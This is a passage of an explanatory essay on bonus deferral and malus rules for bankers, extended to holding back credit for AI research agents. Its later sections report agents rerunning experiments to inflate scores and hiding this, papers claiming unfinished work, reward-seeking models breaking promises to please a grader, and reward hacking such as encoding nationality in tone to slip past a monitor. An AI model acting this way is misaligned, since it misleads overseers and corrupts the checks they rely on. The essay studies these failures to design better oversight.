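Economists could separate the two effects by repeating the 2016 comparison in reverse. If shorter deferral leads banks to shift pay back into bonuses, the bonus share of pay should rise more for senior managers, whose minimum deferral fell by three years, than for the many material risk takers whose minimum was already four years.

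## Whether the rules reduced risk-taking

The evidence that deferring bonuses made banks safer is weak. In experiments, people usually chose safer investments when a later loss could cost them their bonus, but loan officers who simply had to wait for their money checked applications less carefully. Studies of real banks have produced mixed results, partly because regulators introduced the pay rules at about the same time as stricter capital requirements.

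A deferral rule usually means that Anna has to wait for her money and can lose it while she waits. The table shows these two effects separately.

| | The employee keeps the bonus whatever happens | The bank can take the bonus away |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once | Ordinary bonus | Clawback |
| Paid later | Delay alone | Malus |

Most countries introduced bonus deferral at the same time as malus, which lets a bank cancel a deferred bonus before it is paid. If banks then took less risk, the cause could be the delay or the threat of losing the money. Experiments can vary the two separately.

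### Paying loan officers three months later

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested delayed pay on experienced loan officers recruited from Indian banks. The officers made 14,675 decisions on real applications for unsecured small-business loans. A bank had already made or refused these loans, so the economists knew which borrowers had defaulted and could pay the officers by results without waiting.

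The economists randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session. The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for turning an applicant down, so an officer gained from approving a loan only if it had a better than even chance of performing. A volume scheme rewarded every approval, whether or not the loan performed. A stronger scheme paid more for approving loans that performed and imposed a penalty for defaults. In some sessions, officers also had to give up 3 rupees of an allowance for each extra section of the file they read, so the economists could measure how much effort officers put into checking.

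With immediate payment, officers on the stronger scheme were about 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than officers on the basic one. The bank would have earned roughly $150 to $175 more per approved loan.

Cole and colleagues found that delaying payment by 90 days reduced the effort officers put into checking by 5 to 14 percent, with a smaller decline in the quality of approved loans. The change was much larger in one comparison. Under the stronger scheme with immediate payment, officers bought about 1.2 more sections per file than under the basic scheme. When the same payments came 90 days later, they bought about 0.5 fewer. But officers avoided loans that looked risky whether or not payment was delayed.

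Delay appeared to do some good under the volume scheme, where officers approved about as many loans as before but those loans were more profitable. Delay seems to weaken whatever incentive a bonus provides, so it helps when the bonus rewards the wrong thing and does harm when it rewards careful work.

Impatience could explain part of the lost effort. British regulators cited a discount rate of around 30 percent a year for financial executives. At that rate, a three-month wait cuts the value of a payment by about 6 percent. Officers who were short of cash or doubted they would be paid might have discounted it more heavily.

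However, the experiment measured only the downside of delaying pay. The economists already knew how the loans had turned out, so the 90-day delay gave them none of the new evidence that justifies deferral in Hoffmann and colleagues' model. More than 90 percent of the defaults also came in the first five months, whereas Anna's loans failed in year four.

The officers also rated each applicant's credit risk, knowing that the ratings did not affect their pay. Officers on the volume scheme still rated comparable loans more favorably, by as much as 0.16 standard deviations. They may have looked less hard for problems, or convinced themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were sound. Either would weaken the other remedy in the 2009 principles, charging for risk when setting the bonus. If Anna's bank bases that charge on her own assessment of her loans, the prospect of a bonus may already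 have biased her assessment.

### Bonuses that people can lose

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* describes a 2018 experiment by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics. It tested how people respond to the threat of losing a bonus, without making them wait years for the money. Participants invested a hypothetical inheritance and then the money of a hypothetical bank. When investing for the bank, one group earned a cash bonus proportional to any gain, and a second earned the same bonus up to a cap. The third group's bonus was subject to malus, meaning they lost it if the investment failed in the next period.

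People with the proportional bonus took more risk with the bank's money than with their own. Those with malus or a cap chose high-risk investments less often. Malus did not seem to discourage effort. In a task where participants could find more investments by doing arithmetic, 7 percent of the malus group made no attempt, compared with 9 percent of the proportional group and nearly 20 percent of the capped group. Unlike a cap, malus does not limit what extra work can earn.

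The difference in risk-taking between the groups largely disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. To see how this can happen, suppose the bonus is £1 for each percentage point of return in the first year. A safe investment returns 2 percent every year. A risky one has a 40 percent chance each year of returning 10 percent, and otherwise loses money.

| Bonus rule | Average bonus, safe investment | Average bonus, risky investment |
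|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the first year's gain | £2.00 | £4.00 |
| Same, but lost if the second year brings a loss | £2.00 | £1.60 |
| Same, with malus and a 5 percent target | £0 | £1.60 |

Malus makes the safe investment the better choice for the employee. But once the bank adds the target, the safe investment earns the employee nothing, so they have to gamble for any chance of a bonus.

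Competition with colleagues had a similar effect. In 2020 Harris, Tanaka and Soane reported an experiment with 253 participants. City A.M.'s *Bank of England paper says banker bonus cap can reduce excessive risk-taking* identified them as university students. Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on doing better than their peers. Malus and caps reduced risk-taking when pay depended only on a person's own results, but reduced it much less when pay depended on beating others. Participants became more cautious again when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

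Banks often base bonuses on targets and comparisons with peers, so a bank can follow the deferral rules and still reward risk-taking. Harris and colleagues advised regulators to examine all the incentives in a pay package as well as its compliance with the rules. They also warned against drawing direct conclusions about real banks from games played for small sums.

Professional loan officers responded less clearly to the threat of losing money. In another part of the Indian experiment, Cole and colleagues gave officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, about an hour and a half's wages, and took some or all of it back if penalties for bad loans exceeded their other earnings. This resembled a clawback that the employer could always collect. The officers put somewhat more effort into checking and lent slightly more cautiously, but neither difference was statistically significant. A real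 bank can also dismiss an officer who approves bad loans, and that threat might matter more than losing 200 rupees.

### Separating the wait from the threat

Companies often introduce bonus deferral and clawbacks together. Assel (2020), in *Remuneration for Sustainable Value Creation*, argued that this makes it hard to separate their effects using company data, and presented experiments with business students that varied deferral and clawbacks separately.

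In one experiment, Assel and three co-authors asked 167 participants whether they would make an investment that helped the company in the long run but reduced their current bonus. Participants were more willing to invest when the company deferred their bonuses, even though the economic value was the same. Deferral made them think more about their responsibilities as managers and about their reputation. Deferral mattered only for participants who expected to leave the company soon.

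This result favors delay more than the Indian one does. The loan officers received the same number of rupees later, so the wait made their payments worth less, while Assel's participants lost nothing by waiting. If that explains the difference, a bank might avoid some of the harm by increasing deferred bonuses enough to make up for the wait.

A second experiment, with 148 participants, measured the quantity and quality of their work. Deferring bonuses increased quantity but not quality. When the employer could recover the bonus for poor performance on one measure, participants did better on that measure and worse on the other. Allowing recovery also offset the benefits of deferral and lowered overall performance. Executives at companies with new clawbacks had similarly shifted from adjusting accruals to cutting spending.

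Malus might even encourage people who are about to lose their bonuses to gamble. Suppose Anna expects her bank to cancel her £270,000 of unvested awards because her unit is heading for a loss. A trade with a one-in-five chance of recovering the loss is worth £54,000 to her on average. If it fails, the bank loses much more, but Anna has no more deferred pay to lose.

Assel tested for this effect among 212 participants and found little general support. About a third of those who were below target took an excessive risk, compared with a tenth of those who were on target. But overall, people with deferred bonuses that they could lose were no more likely to take excessive risks than people with ordinary bonuses. The exception was participants with medium loss aversion, who took more excessive risks under the deferred scheme when they were below target.

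In the first round, before participants knew how they were doing, 16 percent of those with deferred bonuses they could lose chose the riskiest investment, compared with 8 percent of those with ordinary bonuses. This somewhat unexpected difference was at the edge of statistical significance and came almost entirely from participants who had not seen a reminder of moral values.

Hartmann and Slapničar (2014), in *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, asked 153 students to invest over two periods. Deferral seemed to have no effect on risk-taking in the first period, but in the second it changed how students responded to earlier gains and losses. The second period is closer to a banker's situation, because bankers usually have several years of unvested awards at stake when they make a new decision. An experiment with a single decision can therefore miss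 some of deferral's effects.

### British banks after 2010

Britain's Remuneration Code, which required banks to defer part of their bonuses, took effect in 2010. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, measured how much British banks and other British companies each contributed to risk in the financial system and how sensitive they were to trouble elsewhere in the system. Both measures rose for both groups after 2010, but they rose less for banks.

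*Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* cites this as evidence that the code reduced banks' contribution to systemic risk. The contribution actually grew, but by less than it did at other companies. The code may have caused the difference, but so could the new capital rules for banks, which the other companies did not have to meet.

De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deregulating Banker Pay* that Kleymenova and Tuna's result does not hold when UK banks are compared with EU or US banks. The code may still have reduced risk. The EU adopted similar pay rules in 2010, so British and other European banks could have become safer together, leaving no difference between them. American banks had no deferral requirement, but stress tests and other US reforms could have made them safer too.

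An earlier draft, Kleymenova and Tuna's *Regulation of Executive Compensation* (2016), came closer to testing deferral itself. It found that British banks deferred more of their bonuses under the code, along with some evidence that risk fell as deferral increased. However, deferred bonuses became less sensitive to performance, the opposite of what regulators intended. The share prices of affected firms also rose by about 5 percent around the code's announcement, possibly because investors had feared stricter terms. If the code required little of banks, it is unlikely to have changed their risk-taking much.

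The published paper also found more unforced departures of chief executives at British banks than at other British companies. The new pay terms may have made the job less attractive. If the boldest executives left, banks could have taken less risk because different people were in charge, even if deferral made no one more careful.

### China and other countries

A pay rule has to change bankers' incentives before it can change how much risk they take. Cerasi and colleagues (2020) studied the effect on incentives. An earlier version of their work, *How post-crisis regulation has affected bank CEO compensation* (2017), compared banks in countries that wrote the Financial Stability Board's principles and standards into law with banks elsewhere. In countries with such laws, chief executives' pay came to depend less on short-term profits and more on risk, and chief executives at riskier banks received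 less variable pay than those at safer ones.

The change was especially clear at investment banks and at banks that had previously had weaker risk management, where regulators would most want to see it. But the paper measured pay, and a chief executive may earn less for running a risky bank without making it any safer.

In 2010 China's banking regulator required banks to defer 40 to 50 percent of senior managers' variable pay, paying it out over at least three years. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied 156 executives at 14 listed Chinese banks in *Deferred cash compensation and risk-taking* (2019). Before the rule, riskier banks had chosen to defer less of their executives' pay, so simply comparing banks that deferred more with banks that deferred less would have made deferral appear to reduce risk even if it had no effect.

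American research on the time horizon of pay includes a 2021 paper by Bennett and colleagues, which De Angelis and colleagues cite as finding more tail risk at banks where pay depended more on short-term performance. That finding fits the case for deferral but, like Kolasinski and Yang's on subprime mortgages, doesn't establish cause.

A legal requirement reduces this problem because banks do not choose whether to follow it. But the Chinese rule both delayed payment and allowed banks to withhold the deferred money if they performed poorly, according to World Finance's *Chinese bankers told to curb pay to rein in risks*. The state also owned much of the banking system, and Chinese bankers earned far less than bankers abroad. Risk-taking fell after the rule, but mainly at banks under strong government control, where officials had other ways to make managers cautious.

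### A model in which deferral barely matters

*Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, 2016) uses a model to estimate how bonus rules would have affected American banks before the crisis. The banker in the model gets a fixed share of profits and nothing when the bank makes a loss. Larger swings in profit raise the average bonus, because bonuses are bigger in good years but can't fall below zero in bad ones.

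Deferral in this model means calculating the bonus over a longer period. Suppose a banker receives 1 percent of any profit, and the bank makes £100 million one year and loses £60 million the next. Yearly bonuses would pay the banker £1 million for the first year and nothing for the second, while a single bonus on the combined profit of £40 million would pay £400,000.

The longer period makes risk less rewarding, but the banker still never loses from larger swings, because the bonus can't fall below zero. Reducing risk also has drawbacks for the banker, such as the effort of changing the bank's business. A banker who still gains something from risk has no reason to accept those drawbacks, so the bank stays as risky as it was. Deferral might, however, discourage the banker from adding risk.

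A cap on the bonus can have a stronger effect. If normal profits already earn the banker the maximum bonus, higher profits won't increase it, but lower profits can reduce it. The banker then has a reason to make profits steadier.

Jokivuolle and colleagues fitted the model to 85 American banks, using data on their balance sheets and chief executives' pay from 2004 to 2006. Calculating bonuses over two or five years had no effect on risk. A cap equal to fixed salary reduced the volatility of bank earnings by 13 percent on average, and the reduction at individual banks ranged from zero to 100 percent. Some of the riskiest banks did not respond, because the model gave them a high cost of changing their level of risk. The economists estimated these costs by assuming that each chief executive had already chosen the level of risk that paid them most, so the results depend heavily on that assumption.

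The finding on deferral applies only loosely to real rules. Anna's bank bases her bonus on a single year's profit and then relies on malus. Jokivuolle and colleagues did not explicitly include malus or clawback, though they believed their approach captured the essence of deferral. They still concluded that deferral with malus and clawback seemed ineffective. Their model supports the narrower conclusion that basing bonuses on several years' profit may not be enough to make a banker reduce existing risks.

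### The end of the British bonus cap

Britain removed its bonus cap in October 2023 but did not shorten deferral periods until two years later, so De Angelis and colleagues could study larger bonuses while deferral periods stayed the same. They compared British banks with EU banks, which were still subject to the cap, after the government announced its plan in 2022 and again after regulators confirmed it in 2023. The reform raised top managers' variable pay by about 32 percent relative to that of their EU peers.

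The economists found little evidence that British banks became more likely to fail. The cost of insuring against a bank's default did not clearly rise relative to the EU, nor did measures of extreme losses on bank shares. Weak evidence suggested that insurance costs had started to rise in early 2025, and tail risks can take years to show up.

British banks' market risk did increase. Their betas, which measure how strongly a share's price moves with the whole stock market, rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second, or between 15 and 22 percent of the average. De Angelis and colleagues suggested that managers with more variable pay prefer market risk to risks specific to their own bank because they can offset market risk with their own trades. British banks also borrowed more relative to their equity, which alone would tend to raise their betas, so the two results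 are not independent evidence.

According to De Angelis and colleagues, Colonnello and colleagues found that EU banks' betas, systemic risk and default insurance costs all rose relative to those of American banks after the bonus cap was introduced in 2014. Economists have therefore seen beta rise both when the cap was introduced and when it was removed, although the two changes should have had opposite effects. De Angelis and colleagues argued that the 2014 comparison was less reliable because the cap had little effect on pay at most EU banks outside Britain, and the eurozone debt crisis and new American rules were affecting risk at the same time.

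Even the better British comparison is only about the size of bonuses. If larger bonuses caused the rise in beta, that suggests pay can still influence risk under today's stricter capital rules, but it doesn't show whether longer deferral would have prevented the rise.

### Why the cause is still uncertain

Stricter capital rules are the main rival explanation for any fall in risk after the crisis, because they could have changed the same decisions as the bonus rules. If regulators had made the shareholders of Anna's bank put in enough capital, the shareholders would have had good reason to stop her loans even if the bank paid her whole bonus in cash up front. An economist who looked only at bonuses and loans would see deferral rise and risky lending fall, and might credit deferral for a change that the capital rules caused.

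Bank failures are also too rare to show whether the rules reduced risk-taking. Suppose a country has 20 large banks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing every year, and deferral cuts that chance in half. The chance that no bank fails in ten years is then 13 percent without deferral and 37 percent with it, so a decade without failures would be only modest evidence that deferral worked. Real failures also tend to cluster in crises, which makes the record even harder to interpret.

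Economists use market prices to measure bank risk because the prices change every day, but they reflect what investors expect to happen to their own money. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank's creditors, insurance against the bank's default can stay cheap even while the bank takes more risk. A change in expectations of a rescue could therefore be mistaken for a change in bankers' behavior.

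A stronger test would follow individual decisions. It could be modeled on Sakalauskaite and Harris's 2016 comparison, in which staff who had to wait longer for their bonuses worked at the same banks, under the same capital requirements, as colleagues whose wait did not grow. If banks recorded who approved each loan or trade, economists could compare the two groups' later losses as well as their pay. However, the groups had different jobs, so their decisions would have differed even without the longer wait. The test also could not separate the effect of the longer wait from the effect of giving the bank more time to cancel the bonus.

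For now, the case for forfeitable bonuses is stronger than the case for delay alone. The threat of losing a bonus probably makes people somewhat more cautious, as long as targets or competition with colleagues don't reward them for gambling. Delay is useful mainly because it gives the bank time to discover a failure while it still holds the money. Waiting for a bonus can also make people work less hard, and the studies of real banks don't reliably show whether the added caution outweighs the lost effort.

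## What a reward is for an AI research agent

For an AI research agent, "reward" can mean a training signal that changes the model, selection for more computing time, or a payment to the people or firm running the agent. The banking rules apply fairly well to payments, partly to selection, and hardly at all to training signals. A developer who wants to hold back credit for research claims therefore has to decide which kind. The choice already matters because many research agents overstated their results in tests during 2026.

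### Training, selection and payment

In the table, the operator is whoever runs the agent and sells or publishes its findings.

| Reward | Can someone delay it? | Can someone cancel it before release? | Can someone take it back? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Yes, but the model may have changed by then | Yes | Only by restoring an older copy of the model | The developer |
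| Selection | Yes | Yes | Only computing time not yet used | The developer and anyone who relied on the claim |
| Payment to the operator | Yes, by contract | Yes | Yes, if the operator can pay | The operator's owners and staff |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had used reinforcement learning (RL) to reward the agent's error-rate claim, which failed to replicate four months later. In RL, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward, but the model doesn't keep it, so nothing is left to hold in escrow after the adjustment.

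The developer could instead save the claim and wait four months before adjusting the weights. By then it may have retrained the model many times or replaced it, and an adjustment calculated for the old weights may not suit the new ones. Taking a reward back is harder still, because later training builds on the earlier change. The developer can restore a copy of the model saved before the reward, but it then loses all the training since. It can also penalize similar claims later, but that adds a new training signal without undoing the old one.

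Selection is easier to hold back. A developer with twenty agents has to choose which to keep running, which claims to test on a larger scale and which methods to use in its next model. Some systems make these choices automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps versions of a coding agent based on their benchmark scores.

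Suppose a developer grants a method 1,000 GPU-hours of follow-up work because of the error-rate claim. (A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that train AI models.) The developer releases 400 hours at once and holds the other 600 until someone has repeated the experiment. The replication fails, so the developer cancels the 600. It can't recover the 400 it has used, but it can stop building on the claim and recheck any work that relied on it. Holding back the hours protects the developer's computing time whether or not the agent loses anything by running less.

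Payment to an operator is closest to a banker's bonus. A customer who buys research findings can write a contract that defers part of the fee, cancels that part if a claim fails and requires the operator to return money already received. The operator also chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how carefully to check a result before selling it. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers. Under its review standard, reviewers should compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data, looking for eight kinds of integrity failure. An operator that could lose a deferred fee would have a reason to pay for checks like these.

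### How research agents overstate their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model that already had its basic language abilities. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. After adjusting for the extra training time Sol's method needed, Epoch credited it with 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

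Both models then raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both also described the new methods in detail, although these methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

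Repeating an experiment and reporting only the best run can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method has no effect, but its score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The average gain is zero for a single run, about 1.5 points for the best of ten, and about 2.2 points for the best of forty. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell whether the improvement is real.

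A larger test found more direct misstatements. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, chose the research directions and set the requirements for a good follow-up. Of the agents' 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one problem.

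A paper failed the strict check if it missed a single item. But even when Lee and colleagues relaxed the standard to 90 percent of the items, six of the nine agents had no passing papers. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers. Its papers had no numbers that contradicted the evidence and only one false claim of completed work. But GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have graded its own papers too leniently. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), it graded every paper four times and gave written reasons with pointers to the evidence. Others can use these to look for mistakes, but the procedure doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

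Kirgis and colleagues had a more mixed result. They gave two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and allowed each agent six days and $3,000 of model use. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One agent failed to find a signal inside a model that would show when its data had changed, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents also sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and their final reports gave too much weight to approval from the most lenient one.

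Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result more attractive. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

The same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in the larger test. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a failure, because a mismatch between a paper and its code can be an honest mistake. But nine of the 15 papers claimed work that the agent hadn't done, so this can't explain all of the difference. The instruction to double-check may have helped, and two runs are too few to show how often a model misreports.

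Many of these failures can be detected without a long wait. Lee and colleagues evaluated all 135 papers in about 28 minutes each because the grader could compare the papers with their code and logs. Escrow is more useful for a claim that matches its records but turns out to be a fluke when tested on new data.

### Testing the comparison with bankers

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model of deferred pay, the manager is impatient, has limited liability, and may have a better offer elsewhere. Cancelling or recovering pay also requires someone who is still there to lose it, and the threat can change behavior only if that person knows the rule.

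| Condition | Training signal | Selection | Payment to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | The developer sets it | The developer bears the cost of waiting | Yes, because waiting ties up money |
| Outside option | None | None for the agent | Yes, other customers |
| Limited liability | The developer can set a penalty of any size | The agent can lose only future computing time | Yes, the operator's assets |
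| Existence until the check | The model may have retired | The claim remains, but the agent may not | Usually, unless the firm closes |
| Awareness of the rule | Only from training or instructions | Only from training or instructions | Yes, from the contract |

RL often discounts later rewards, commonly by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number between zero and one. But the developer chooses γ and can set it to one to count later rewards in full. An agent therefore needs no compensation for waiting, and there is no impatience to include in Hoffmann and colleagues' payout formula.

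Waiting still has a drawback for the developer, because a claim may lose its value before anyone checks it. According to Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most either no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of publication. This differs from a failed replication, because many of the findings may have been correct for the models that existed when they were published.

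An operator does have to pay its staff and computing bills while it waits. If a customer holds back £60,000 of a £100,000 fee for a year and the operator borrows at 10 percent, the delay costs the operator £6,000. The operator can ask for a higher fee or sell to a customer who pays sooner. The raises that followed longer deferral at British banks are therefore relevant to operators, but they are not evidence of what an agent would require. An operator could also offset deferral by charging a larger flat fee and a smaller fee for successful claims, as a banker can move pay from bonus to salary.

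Limited liability also applies to operators. A firm can't return more money than it has, and its owners may be able to close it and start another. A developer can make a training penalty as large as it likes, but the penalty doesn't compensate anyone who relied on a false claim.

Even with no limit on penalties, rewards can favor gamed claims if the later check misses enough of them. Suppose a sound claim earns 400 GPU-hours and an impressive but gamed one would earn 1,000. The developer holds back all the credit until the check, which catches half of the gamed claims. A gamed claim still earns 500 hours on average, so a developer that selects agents by the credit they earn will tend to keep those that game. This calculation doesn't depend on human psychology, and it is also why holding back Anna's whole bonus did not make safe loans the better choice for her.

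Models may also be replaced sooner than bankers. Owen and Bye reported that new frontier models came out after Epoch built its test but before it finished the write-up. A developer can't penalize an agent that it retired before a replication failed. Penalizing the successor for similar claims might be useful training, but the successor didn't make the original claim. Holding back the operator's fee avoids this problem as long as the operator still exists, whichever model it now uses.

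Two lessons from banking apply to both selection and payment. Waiting gives the decision maker more evidence, and unreleased credit is easier to cancel than credit someone has spent. Other results were about people and may not apply to models. The Indian loan officers' loss of effort is no reason to expect a model to work less carefully when its reward comes later, and a developer can't predict from the experiments on forfeitable bonuses how a model would respond to a similar rule.

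### What a model believes about its grader

A banker can read the clawback terms in her contract, while a model might learn about an escrow rule from its instructions, documents in its training data or repeated rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such knowledge changes a model's behavior. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

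Researchers trained two copies of the same model version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
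|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues concluded that RL can make models pursue the grader's approval even against their developers' wishes, which they call reward-seeking. In a separate experiment, a different OpenAI model became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests.

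This is partly good news for an escrow rule. The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it saw the documents, and learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut this to 9 percent. Telling a research agent that only claims that replicate will earn full credit might likewise make it more careful. (Some of the drop may have come from reading so much about honesty, which is why the gap between the two copies is better evidence than either rate alone.)

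But a model that is honest because it expects to be checked may stop being honest when it doesn't. It might also learn that the grader rewards claims that pass replication and look for ways to make unsound claims pass. The experiment measured broken promises on coding tasks, so it can't show how often either would happen in research.

### Rewarding later outcomes can corrupt the check

A developer that trains an agent on the results of later replications gives the agent a reason to influence them. Deferred bonuses have a similar weakness. If Anna's borrowers ran into trouble before her bonus vested, she could arrange new loans to keep them afloat until it did. A research agent might influence a replication by writing the code that the replicating team will use, choosing the test data or training the model that acts as the reviewer. The longer the agent can earn credit for its work, the more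 of these steps can increase its reward.

An agent can also weaken a check without intending to. In one case that Lee and colleagues examined, Fable 5 left four experiments out of its schedule and then built a program to check its progress against the same schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete because the four missing experiments weren't on the schedule. A replicator who reused this program would have made the same mistake. If a developer rewarded the agent whenever such checks passed, training could reinforce the habit.

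*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, examines reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want. It distinguishes hacks that an agent can complete in one step from those that need several, such as disabling a sensor now to cheat later. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when no one can detect them.

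Ordinary RL chooses an action at step i to maximize the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …,

where r(i) is the reward at step i. An action can therefore be worthwhile because it makes later rewards easier to get. MONA maximizes only

r_now(i) + r_approval(i).

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimization is therefore short-sighted, or myopic, and the overseer looks ahead. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if the overseer understands and approves of each step. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent under MONA, unlike one under ordinary RL, has no incentive to control later states or rewards when choosing an action.

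The MONA paper compared ordinary RL with MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate tests that it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the separate tests. This setting resembles one in which a research agent helps design its own replication.

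In another setting, a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decisions on that tone. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

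The last setting was a simple game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Under ordinary RL, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, nearly doubling its reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the experiment and reports a reward-hacking rate of 91.5 percent under ordinary RL and zero under MONA when the overseer's approval was perfect.

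MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result determined the approval. The hidden hints about nationality came back because they still improved the result. The researchers also ranked ways of giving approval by safety, with an overseer's own prediction near the safe end. The least safe way was to wait for the real outcome and pass the reward back to the earlier action, which makes MONA the same as ordinary RL. Training an agent on escrowed credit that depends on replication would belong at the least safe end.

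However, MONA doesn't solve the problem that escrow is meant to address. An agent can still use a single-step hack, winning immediate approval with a claim that looks convincing but is wrong. The agent may also fail to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Two of their three experimental settings had only two steps, and the third was a small game, so none resembled a research project lasting months.

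### Delaying selection but not training

A developer can respond to the objection by using different rewards at different times. When an agent reports a result, the developer immediately trains it on an overseer's judgment of the experiment's design and on whether the paper matches the logs. Four months later, the developer uses the replication result to decide whether to release more computing time and whether anyone should build on the claim. The developer never trains the agent on the replication result, so training does not directly teach it to influence the replication.

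How much the check helps depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 600 are sound and 400 are gamed, and the check passes 90 percent of the sound claims and 20 percent of the gamed ones. If the developer uses the check only to choose among finished claims, 540 sound and 80 gamed claims pass, so 87 percent of the claims it builds on are sound. If it trains the agents on the check until their gamed claims pass as often as sound ones, 540 sound and 360 gamed claims pass, and the sound share falls to 60 percent, the same as with no check.

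Selection can have the same effect if the developer repeats it often enough. Suppose an honest version of an agent gets 85 percent of its claims through replication, and a version that leaves convenient errors in shared test code gets 95 percent through. A developer that keeps the version with the higher pass rate will keep the dishonest one, even if it never trains either version on the results. If the developer then makes many slightly altered copies and chooses among them, the selected agents may get better at influencing the replication check. The MONA proof does not rule this out, because it covers what training rewards an agent for and not how a developer chooses among agents.

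A reward-seeking model might also learn that replication results decide which versions survive. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could pursue a grader's approval to serve another goal, such as avoiding modification. Delayed payments to operators create a related problem, because an operator that earns more when claims pass may switch to whichever model gets the most claims passed.

Delaying selection is therefore safer when the developer uses replication results to reject individual claims than when it uses them to breed new agents. Agents should also have no control over who does the replication or what code and data the replicators use. This argument rests on the MONA experiments and arithmetic. No one has tested a research system that trains on immediate approval and delays selection for months, so no one knows how many rounds of selection agents would need to learn to get around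 the check.

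## Setting the escrow period for research credit

When a developer holds back credit for research claims, it is usually better to release it after a completed check than on a fixed date. Copying British regulators would mean measuring how long flaws take to surface and holding the credit until most of them have. That works less well for research than for banking, because much of the delay in research comes from waiting for someone to check the work, and AI agents can now try to reproduce a machine learning result in hours.

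### How long journals take to retract papers

Retraction records are research's closest equivalent to the PRA's records of when banks discovered bad decisions. A journal retracts a paper to tell readers to stop relying on it. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) covers 15,461 articles that journals retracted an average of 918 days, or about two and a half years, after publication.

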